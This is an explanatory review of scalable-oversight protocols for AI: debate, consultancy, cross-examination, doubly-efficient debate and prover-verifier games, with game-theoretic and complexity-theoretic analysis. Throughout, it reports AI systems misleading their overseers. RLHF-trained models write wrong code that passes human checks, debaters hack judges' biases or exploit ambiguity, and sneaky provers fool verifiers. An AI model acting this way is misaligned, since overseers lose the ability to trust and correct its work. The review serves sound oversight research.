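# Dividing AI oversight into roles: debaters, judges, critics, estimators and market participants

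## What is divided up when AI oversight is split into roles?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Some proposals divide the supervision among several parties. For example, one AI produces an answer, another attacks it, and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, gives a verdict that determines the outcome and the reward. The rules for who speaks when, who sees what, and how each role earns its reward make up a *protocol*. The best-known proposal is debate, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a contest between two AIs before a human judge. In another proposal, market making, one AI predicts the judge's final view and a second tries to change that view.

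Code review is a useful running example. Suppose an AI system submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared program, that alters ninety files of an online shop's payment software. The human reviewer has an afternoon but would need a week to understand every line. Reviewers already face milder versions of this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found that the number and size of AI-assisted pull requests added to reviewers' burden.

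Checking the code change involves several jobs. Someone proposes the code and claims that it works, someone else looks for faults, and the author defends the code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AIs might share this work. The reviewing AI alleges that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewing AI then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewing AI replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. The human now has to decide only which version is installed, which takes a minute.

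Estimating doubt is another separate job. An experienced reviewer often cannot name a bug but can tell where bugs are likely, such as in a tangled module with few tests, and can ask for more evidence there. Finally, someone should audit the decider. A tired reviewer may trust confident prose, and an AI in training may learn to exploit that. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call exploiting a judge's biases *judge hacking*. Judges have difficulty noticing it themselves. In the experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), only 13 of 194 written explanations from debates that included a biased argument alluded to the bias.

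Many organisations merge these jobs. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Whatever the true figure, an agent reviewing its own code can miss a bug by repeating the misunderstanding that caused it.

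### Why approval is a poor reward

Supervision matters most during training, when the verdict becomes the reward and so shapes what the AI does next. Some work needs no human judge, because a program can check a numerical answer, a formal proof or a test case. But such checks don't cover everything. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI carrying out a social-science study. Nobody writes an instruction against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one, and no automatic test would catch an AI that did so. In the payment software, a test can check whether a charge goes through, but not whether the next engineer can safely modify the code.

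In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the AI towards outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: R*, whether the output is correct; R^human, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct; and R^train, the easily computed proxy that training maximises. Raising R^train raises R* only as far as the two agree. If the person reviewing an AI's code makes predictable mistakes, the AI can get a higher reward by exploiting those mistakes than by fixing the code.

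Wen and colleagues tested this on programming tasks. They gave students ten minutes to judge each program and let them run their own tests. After the AI's training, students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs' correctness barely changed. The AI had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' tests, and its code had become harder to read. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the model was small by present standards and the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, as a stand-in for human opinion. The mechanism requires only that wrong answers can look right and that training rewards answers for looking right.

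Using an AI as the judge doesn't remove the incentive to please the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF is the same kind of training with feedback from an AI, a model arguing alone began writing lines such as "The judge is convinced". Agreeing with the user is another easy way to please. Whether training causes this agreement is less settled, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence as mostly observational.

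### Two questions to ask of every protocol

Each role needs a reward in training, and small differences in what earns that reward matter. An AI reviewer that earns a point for every fault it reports will report faults that do not exist. If it earns the point only when the judge upholds the fault, it gains from inventing faults only where the judge cannot tell they are invented.

The second question is what somebody must still be able to verify. In the exchange about the library, the judge must look up a version number and understand how it bears on the claim that the whole change works. A protocol can reduce what someone must check, but it always leaves something to check, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that check.

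*Consultancy*, the usual comparison protocol in this field, shows both questions most clearly. A single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The consultant aims to persuade, and there is no opponent with a reason to bring up what it leaves out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. They intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has much the same structure, because one model argues and the user asks questions and decides.

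A protocol that beats consultancy may not have achieved much, because forcing an AI to defend answers it would not have chosen makes the baseline artificially weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore prefer *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for its own answer (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). A second useful baseline is direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help, because a protocol that cannot improve on it has not helped the judge.

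The word "debate" also refers to a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer wins. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes this procedure, and *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates it into two parts, the pooling of several answers and the communication between models. Multi-agent debate is meant to get a better answer from a group of peers, while judge-mediated debate is meant to let a weaker party supervise a stronger one. If five models discuss the pull request and all five overlook the library version, the majority answer will overlook it too. Two debaters built from one model may also share that blind spot, but one of them has an incentive to find the problem.

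### Some game theory

Once each role has its own reward, the roles form a game. The game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, if the judge's verdict on the library version gives the coding AI a payoff of +1, the reviewing AI gets −1. This helps oversight because the two cannot both gain from keeping quiet about a bug. Some protocols with two AIs are not zero-sum. In the protocol that Elasky and colleagues study, a *proposer* writes an answer and a *critic* says whether it is right and why. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

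A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other side does. Suppose the judge always runs the disputed function and gives the coding AI one point if it stated the function's output correctly. Stating the true output is then a dominant strategy, because a false statement can't score higher, whatever the reviewing AI says.

Many games have no such strategy. Suppose an author must hide one bug in one of two files, and a reviewer has time to read only one. Reading either file fails if the author used the other. Now suppose the author must first commit to using the first file with probability p, and the reviewer learns p before choosing which file to read. If p = 1, the reviewer reads the first file and always catches the bug. More generally, the reviewer reads the likelier file and succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). The author's best commitment is therefore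 p = 1/2, which means being caught half the time. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* combines a best commitment by the side that moves first (the leader) with a best reply by the side that follows. The more familiar *Nash equilibrium* has no leader and is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, as when the author and reviewer each pick a file by tossing a coin.

The distinction affects how much a theorem about oversight guarantees. "For every dishonest author there is a reviewer who wins" is a much weaker statement than "there is a reviewer who wins against every dishonest author", because the winning reviewer may depend in complicated ways on the author it faces. Li and colleagues argue that training towards dominant strategies is also much more stable in practice.

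### Some proof theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, includes a problem like the overseer's. An untrusted *prover* with great computing power claims that a statement is true, and a *verifier* that follows the rules but has limited computing power must decide whether to accept the claim.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who receives a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. The organiser picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with no conflicts passes. If J is 200 and the schedule has one conflict, the check has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Checking all 200 requirements would make the organiser certain but save no time.

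Any such procedure should be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest party can win with a true claim, and *soundness* means that a dishonest party cannot win with a false one. The single random check is perfectly complete but barely sound. Neither property is worth much alone. A reviewer who rejects every pull request never lets a bug through, but never accepts correct code either. With two debaters, completeness requires that an honest defender of a true claim can beat any opponent, and soundness requires that an honest opponent can beat any defender of a false claim. When the outcome depends partly on chance, theorists require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these probabilities.

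These definitions suit claims that a program can check. But a program cannot check much of what an overseer wants to know, such as whether a customer would understand that a button charges their card. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, represent a person's answers to such questions with an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. With this *human-judgement oracle*, theorists can measure the oversight a protocol needs by the number of questions it puts to people, however long the program under review is. The debaters may also consult the oracle, but their queries represent predictions of what people would say, based on what the debaters learned in training, and take up nobody's time.

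This is a strong idealisation. Zhang and colleagues observe that such analyses treat human judgements as defining what is correct, but that a real person can get even a simple check wrong. The model therefore leaves out the job of auditing the decider.

Two classes of problem recur in the theory. One of them, *NP*, contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Suppose the payment software has sixty on/off settings, and someone asks whether any combination of them makes a certain quick test fail. There are more than a quintillion combinations, but if someone names one that makes the test fail, a single run confirms it. A "no" is harder to demonstrate, because no single run shows that every combination passes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook example of an NP problem, in which the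 proof is an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula.

*PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the question), however long it takes. These are also the problems that a long contest of moves and replies can settle. The answer to a question q is "yes" when there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a further move x₂, and so on, such that an easy check H(q, x₀, x₁, …) of the question and all the moves comes out true. NP is the special case with one move and no reply. Irving and colleagues illustrate the longer contest with the board game Go, played with a turn limit. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

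The score is evidence about the opening only if both players are strong. Lechner and colleagues argue similarly that even if the honest side in a debate has a winning strategy, an AI in training may not find it.

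## How can two opposed debaters help a judge who could not find the answer alone?

In the debate protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs see the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its probability of winning. After training, users can stop once the debaters have given their answers, because the debate's only purpose was to shape those answers.

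"AI Safety via Debate" includes an example about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debaters have followed one line of argument to the point that decides the matter, without listing all the merits of the two places. A debater who drops that line, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. The judge shouldn't stop as soon as the answer seems obvious, because Bali looked best after Bob's first statement but Alaska looked best after Alice's reply. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

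Unlike a consultant, neither debater has to defend an assigned answer, so neither has to lie, though one still might if lying helped them win. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent a chance to win by exposing the lie, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. For any kind of question where the claim is false, the same training will teach debaters to lie well.

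The claim that debate favors true answers needs testing, and whether it holds probably depends on the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts a system of equations or a game of Go, where it is easy to establish who won, with the choice of a restaurant or an immigration policy, where the more convincing answer may not be the more accurate one.

### A disputed sum

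Arithmetic gives a clear example of how a lie can be easy to refute. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and is asked for the total of eight refunds in the online shop's records: 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5. The true total is 44. Alice claims it is 45, and Bob disputes this.

In the first round, Alice must state the total of the first four refunds and the total of the last four. The true totals are 23 and 21, but hers have to add up to 45, so at least one must be false. She says 23 and 22. The judge adds them and finds no contradiction. Bob, who has done the sums, says the 22 is wrong.

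In the second round, Alice must say how much of the 22 comes from the refunds of 6 and 2, and how much from the refunds of 8 and 5. She says 8 and 14. The judge adds these and again finds no contradiction, but Bob disputes the 14. In the third round, the judge looks up the last two refunds, 8 and 5, and adds them. Alice loses because the sum is 13, not 14.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't have removed it, because when two subtotals add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. If she had truthfully claimed 44, Bob could have disputed any part he liked and the judge would have found the last pair correct. The honest side wins either way, and the judge does three additions. Doubling the number of refunds adds one round, so a million refunds would take about twenty rounds.

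Irving and colleagues use debate to count the prime numbers below a very large number. One debater states the count for each half of the range, and the other picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

The method also works for any computation whose memory is small enough to write down. A program with n bits of memory can run for about 2ⁿ steps before it repeats itself. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run includes a false step. After about n rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can check. A short debate can therefore settle a computation exponentially longer than any the judge could follow, which is why debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare this with ordinary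 training, where a judge who must supply the answers can teach only what the judge can work out. A judge who checks proposed answers can handle problems in NP, and each further statement in a debate extends the range of problems the judge can decide.

But a debater has to know what the memory contains halfway through the run. With 100 bits of memory, the run could last more than 10³⁰ steps, and no computer could reach the middle. The theorem therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They use the theorem as an analogy to argue that the judge's limitations need not limit the AI.

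The example also depends on totals combining by addition. Many judgements combine evidence less simply. You can't decide whether the payment software will be easy to maintain by judging each half and adding the verdicts, and ten weak signs of trouble can together make a strong case even though Bob could fairly call any one of them weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater making it has overstated it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

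### The digit experiment

In 2018 AI systems were far from able to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a handful of its inked pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

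Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded, so the improvement did not come just from having two digits to choose from instead of ten.

The liar had to name a digit before the first pixel appeared. Without this rule, the liar could leave the choice open and win if the judge picked any wrong digit, and the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In the disputed sum, Alice likewise has to commit to a figure for each half before Bob chooses which to attack.

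The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this. The debaters could reveal only inked pixels. This seemingly neutral restriction could favour the liar, because an honest debater had no way to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI oversight. The debaters were search programs that could try out thousands of moves on the judge beforehand, the judge was not a person, and the evidence consisted of pixels, which need no interpretation. The experiment does show that evidence chosen by two opponents can be much more informative than evidence chosen at random. Later experiments with language models are a better test of whether this carries over to arguments.

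### Questioning a copy of the opponent

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes work at OpenAI in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, but free-form debates didn't work reliably even with very able judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, asked new ones to gain time and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

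The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim, much as in the sum, and found that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second figure, she says that she meant 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says that "between 5 and 10" obviously leaves out 5. Each reply would be reasonable alone, but she needs both to defend her total, and they contradict each other about whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

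Their remedy is *cross-examination*. Bob may question a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim, before she knew which part he would attack. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, he attacks the addition, and if it says no, he attacks the count. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

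In a case this small, Bob could have asked Alice what she meant. Cross-examination matters when a precise definition would take more words than the judge can read. In one of the physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that an iceberg's displacement increases when air escapes from it, and that water therefore spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent attacked one step, and the ice together with its air when the opponent attacked the other. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch, and the explanation often failed.

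In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Plain debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could settle any debate by searching all possible exchanges, using only enough memory to hold one at a time. With cross-examination, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. Nobody could write out such a proof for the judge, but if Alice has a specific one in mind, her copies will answer consistently about any line of it, and Bob can look for a false line. If she has none, her copies will eventually contradict one another. The argument assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies would say, which is plausible if both debaters are the same model.

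Unlike a person, a language model can be copied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe in their work on doubly-efficient debate that this only requires questioning the same model without showing it the later messages.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that their rules create a game with no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down, because a dishonest Alice wants to give answers that her copies will match but Bob can't predict, even though Bob may be another copy of her. The researchers also worried about their instruction that judges assume one debater is completely honest. This lets the judge look for a single lie instead of weighing two long cases, but it may not reward an AI for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

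### Making honesty affordable

In both the halving method and the NEXP result, the honest debater may have to carry out an exponentially long computation. A real AI can't do that, so a liar might win because working out the truth takes too much computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *doubly-efficient debate* to remove this problem. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to do the task once, and the number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of the task.

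In the simplest version, Alice does the task and writes out every step, including her prediction of what people would say wherever the task calls for human judgement. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking the human-judgement oracle at most one question. If the step is right, Alice's answer stands.

An honest Alice has to do the task only once, and an honest Bob does it once and compares his steps with hers. Unlimited computing power would not help the dishonest side, because a written record that ends in a false conclusion contains at least one false step. For a task of T steps, the honest side's computation grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the task itself. The judge can look up parts of the record without reading all of it. Where the judge has to read the whole exchange, the researchers use halving instead, and the amount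 of reading grows with the memory the task uses.

Real judgements are less clear-cut than an oracle's yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, told to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People will disagree about some studies, so one debater, Alice, predicts what share of raters would see a flaw, say three quarters. If the other debater, Bob, disputes the figure, the judge asks raters and compares the share who see a flaw with Alice's prediction.

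A dishonest debater can also exploit randomness. Irving and colleagues had noticed that the halving method fails for computations with random steps, because Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the whole run is extremely improbable. In the newer protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and both debaters contribute a random number to the draw that decides it. If either debater picks their number at random, the other cannot control the result.

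A thousand predictions that are each slightly off could together still change the conclusion, so the theorem covers only tasks with limited sensitivity. If every probability in people's answers shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times that amount. For these tasks, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the number of human judgements grows with K². The protocol saves effort only if K² is much smaller than the number of steps, but for some tasks K is as large as the number of steps.

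The theorem establishes that the number of ratings needed stays the same however long the task becomes, but that number can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a task with K = 1 could require about 20 million ratings of the one disputed judgement, though a tighter analysis might reduce that figure a good deal.

The more basic limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post on the same research, explains why this may be infeasible. An AI may have learned a quick and accurate rule of thumb from its training data, and the only justification a person could check might be about as long as that data. In the code review, an AI might be right that a module will fail under heavy load but have no practical way to explain why in steps the reviewer could follow.

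One remedy is to let the debaters argue in larger steps that only they can judge, and to break down a step only when Bob disputes it. This works if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Sometimes neither debater can, which makes the argument obfuscated, and handling such arguments requires separate protocols.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately on any question, and they leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. Their proposal also differs from the 2018 one because the debate continues after training, though without people taking part. Users trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

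### How much the judge has to read

Counting the questions put to people leaves out the time it takes to read the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *debate query complexity*, the fewest bits, across the input and the debate, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points out that the output she wrote is 1. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for that gate's value and its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule. The total is log₂(s) + 3 bits, which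 is 13 for a circuit of 1,024 gates and 33 for one of about a billion.

The researchers extend this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. In an ordinary debate, the judge reaches a verdict by following a procedure, which is itself a computation. So Alice also writes out what the judge would have computed, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then reads only one step of that computation instead of the whole debate. For an input of n bits, the number of bits the judge inspects grows only in proportion to log n.

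No protocol can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to read next, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places in total. If the right answer might depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three bits.

By the paper's estimate, the judge needs to inspect about 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but that is better understood as the minimum. If the smallest known circuit for the problem had a trillion gates, 43 bits would be guaranteed to suffice. Both numbers are so small that the difference hardly matters in practice.

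It matters much more that the measure counts all bits equally. At the end of these debates, the judge checks something like whether 1 AND 0 equals 0. Whether a customer would understand that a button charges their card is also a single bit, but finding out might take a week of user testing. The measure also doesn't count the length of the debate, so Alice may have to write out billions of values for the judge to read 33 bits. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgement and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems. Their result concerns how precisely two opponents can direct a judge's attention, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to judge the point they direct it to.

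### A judge with other priorities

These theorems all assume that the judge rules on the question the protocol sets. Collman (2021), in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, argues that a human judge often wouldn't. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question and describes a practical way to make a global catastrophe less likely. He adds that his winning would train AIs to offer more information like this. A judge who cares about consequences might well vote for Bob despite being sure that the answer is 4.

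Sufficiently capable debaters will nearly always know something more valuable than the answer to the question. Their statements have a length limit, so answering the question leaves less room for the more valuable information. Collman concludes that with optimal play, the debate will usually have little to do with the question. This could happen gradually in training, as debaters add more and more helpful material to their answers until it crowds out the answers themselves.

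If debaters gave valuable advice instead of answering the question, people could no longer steer training by choosing the questions. A dishonest debater could also choose from a much wider range of statements to find whatever best exploits the judge's biases, such as a promise to save the world.

One reader replied that the judge sees both statements, and so can act on Bob's advice and still mark Alice's answer as correct. Collman agreed that the judge could do this but doubted that the judge would want to, and later compared the situation to someone in a burning building asking when to have lunch. One debater reports the fire, and the other says that one o'clock would be best. Hardly any judge would reward the debater who named a time, because the judge wants to hear about the next fire too.

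The same reader also argued that if rewarding such non-answers is good for the world, there is no problem, and if it is bad, a sensible judge will refuse. The trouble would then come only from judges whom a debater can manipulate, which was already a known risk. Collman conceded that the harm depends on manipulation. But if good judges sometimes reward non-answers for good reasons, a winning non-answer is no longer a warning sign, and manipulation becomes harder to detect. This claim is more convincing than the broader one the post's title suggests.

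The judge's 2018 instruction to reward the most useful true statement makes this problem worse. By that standard, a warning about the fire beats an answer about the lunch hour, and nobody has broken a rule. A stricter instruction would help only as long as the judge obeyed it, and Collman doubts that any human judge always would. Hiding the debaters' statements from the world and using only the verdict doesn't solve the problem, because the verdict still shapes future behaviour. Adding an AI that argues for following the rules doesn't solve it either. If its arguments reliably persuaded the judge, a strong debater would have foreseen them and answered the question in the first place.

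Collman expects less trouble when the judge sees only one small step of an argument, since the case for breaking the rules may not fit in that step. Allowing only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers should also work in practice, because it leaves Bob no room to give his advice. But it also prevents a debater from pointing out that a question rests on a mistake, which is the only safe answer to some questions.

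## Should the AI that proposes an answer also help people judge it?

A debater chooses an answer and then argues for it. Its reward depends only on whether it convinces the judge, so it gains by choosing whichever answer will be easiest to defend. *Splitting Debate up into Two Subsystems*, a July 2020 LessWrong post by Nandi, proposed giving the two jobs to separate AIs. Nandi sees safeguards such as cross-examination as treating the problem after it arises, and would rather prevent it.

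In this proposal, an *option generator* learns from many questions about values that people have already answered, and predicts which solution a person would propose or pick. It never talks to the person whose choices it predicts, and ideally has no way to influence that person's values. An *epistemic helper* helps people think about the options and is rewarded for how much it helps. Sometimes one of the two is enough, because a very good helper might enable people to find solutions themselves, and people can judge some options without help.

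Nandi returns to the choice between Alaska and Bali, where the judge has no passport for Bali but could get one quickly. The debater arguing for Bali has no reason to mention the passport. The debater arguing for Alaska may not mention it either, if the other debater could obviously reply that a passport is quick to get. The judge could then choose Bali without learning that they urgently need to apply for a passport. A helper with no stake in either destination could tell the judge to apply.

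Nandi admits having no good proposal for building such a helper, and each of the suggested rewards has a weakness. If the reward depends on whether people feel they understand more, the helper will learn to produce that feeling. The reward could instead depend on how well people later predict events, other people's judgements or their own happiness. But predictions about happiness can be self-fulfilling, since someone who expects to love Bali may love it for that reason. A third option is to test whether people get better at solving problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A helper could raise those scores by coaching people for the test, and no such test exists for a question like whether the payment software will be easy to maintain. Even an honest helper could raise so many considerations that people never decide.

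One commenter objected that a helper scored on the accuracy of people's predictions could raise its score by steering them towards easy questions or by making the world more predictable. The commenter thought such helpers were dangerous if the consequences of what they say affect their planning or training. Nandi agreed that the incentive exists but argued that the danger depends on how powerful the AI is. Making the world more predictable is often much harder than teaching someone to predict it better, so such a helper could be safe in the short term. This argument is reasonable for weak systems, but scalable oversight is mainly meant for powerful ones.

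The option generator can't argue for a bad option, but it still earns its reward when people pick an option that looks better than it is. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs passed the students' inspection without any argument in their favour.

### Provers that a weak verifier can follow

Nandi's design is only a sketch, but researchers have trained systems that separate producing an answer from checking it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game in which two AIs learn the roles of prover and verifier. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover tries to convince it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is true, so the verifier should rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them. In theory, only some versions of the game lead to this behaviour, including Stackelberg games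 in which the verifier is the leader.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to grade-school maths problems with known answers. They wanted the solutions to be *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check. Both AIs came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used only about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

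In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then told to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it rates highly. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it.

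OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's errors on one word problem changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A verifier can catch the first error by checking the multiplication alone, but it has to compare the solution with the question to catch the second.

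Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily optimised provers. Training with the verifier raised accuracy by about half as much, but people could still judge the solutions as well as before training. The lost accuracy is known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

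The most encouraging result for oversight is that people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, even though the prover had trained only with the small verifier. In another version, the prover had no helpful or sneaky role and earned reward just for convincing the verifier. The verifier still became harder to fool, but people got no better at judging the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

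The method needs problems with known answers, at least in training, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it on only one set of fairly easy problems. It also needs answers that someone can justify in words. People recognise faces easily, for example, but can't explain how. In theory, if the prover could be any function, a stable outcome of the game would make the verifier's checking complete and sound, but this isn't guaranteed for real networks.

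Zhang and colleagues tested soundness without specially training the models. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that Haiku was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These figures cover only two ways of deceiving and don't measure completeness.

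Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by training one AI to find the answer and another to explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system. Their *solver* learns only to get answers right, and a *translator* learns to rewrite the solution for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the usual way scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

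Like Nandi's helper, the translator doesn't choose the answer, but it is still rewarded for convincing someone of an answer. It only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached it. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is valid wherever it came from, but it could matter a great deal if the answer is a plan and people want to know the AI's actual reasons for it.

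### Critics, and a check on the critics

Another approach is to train an AI to find faults. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read an AI's critiques. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, and increasing a model's size improved its critiques more than its summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published work on critics that find bugs. *LeanPRM* (2026), a study of AI proof checkers, describes these critics as the closest equivalent to such checkers outside mathematics.

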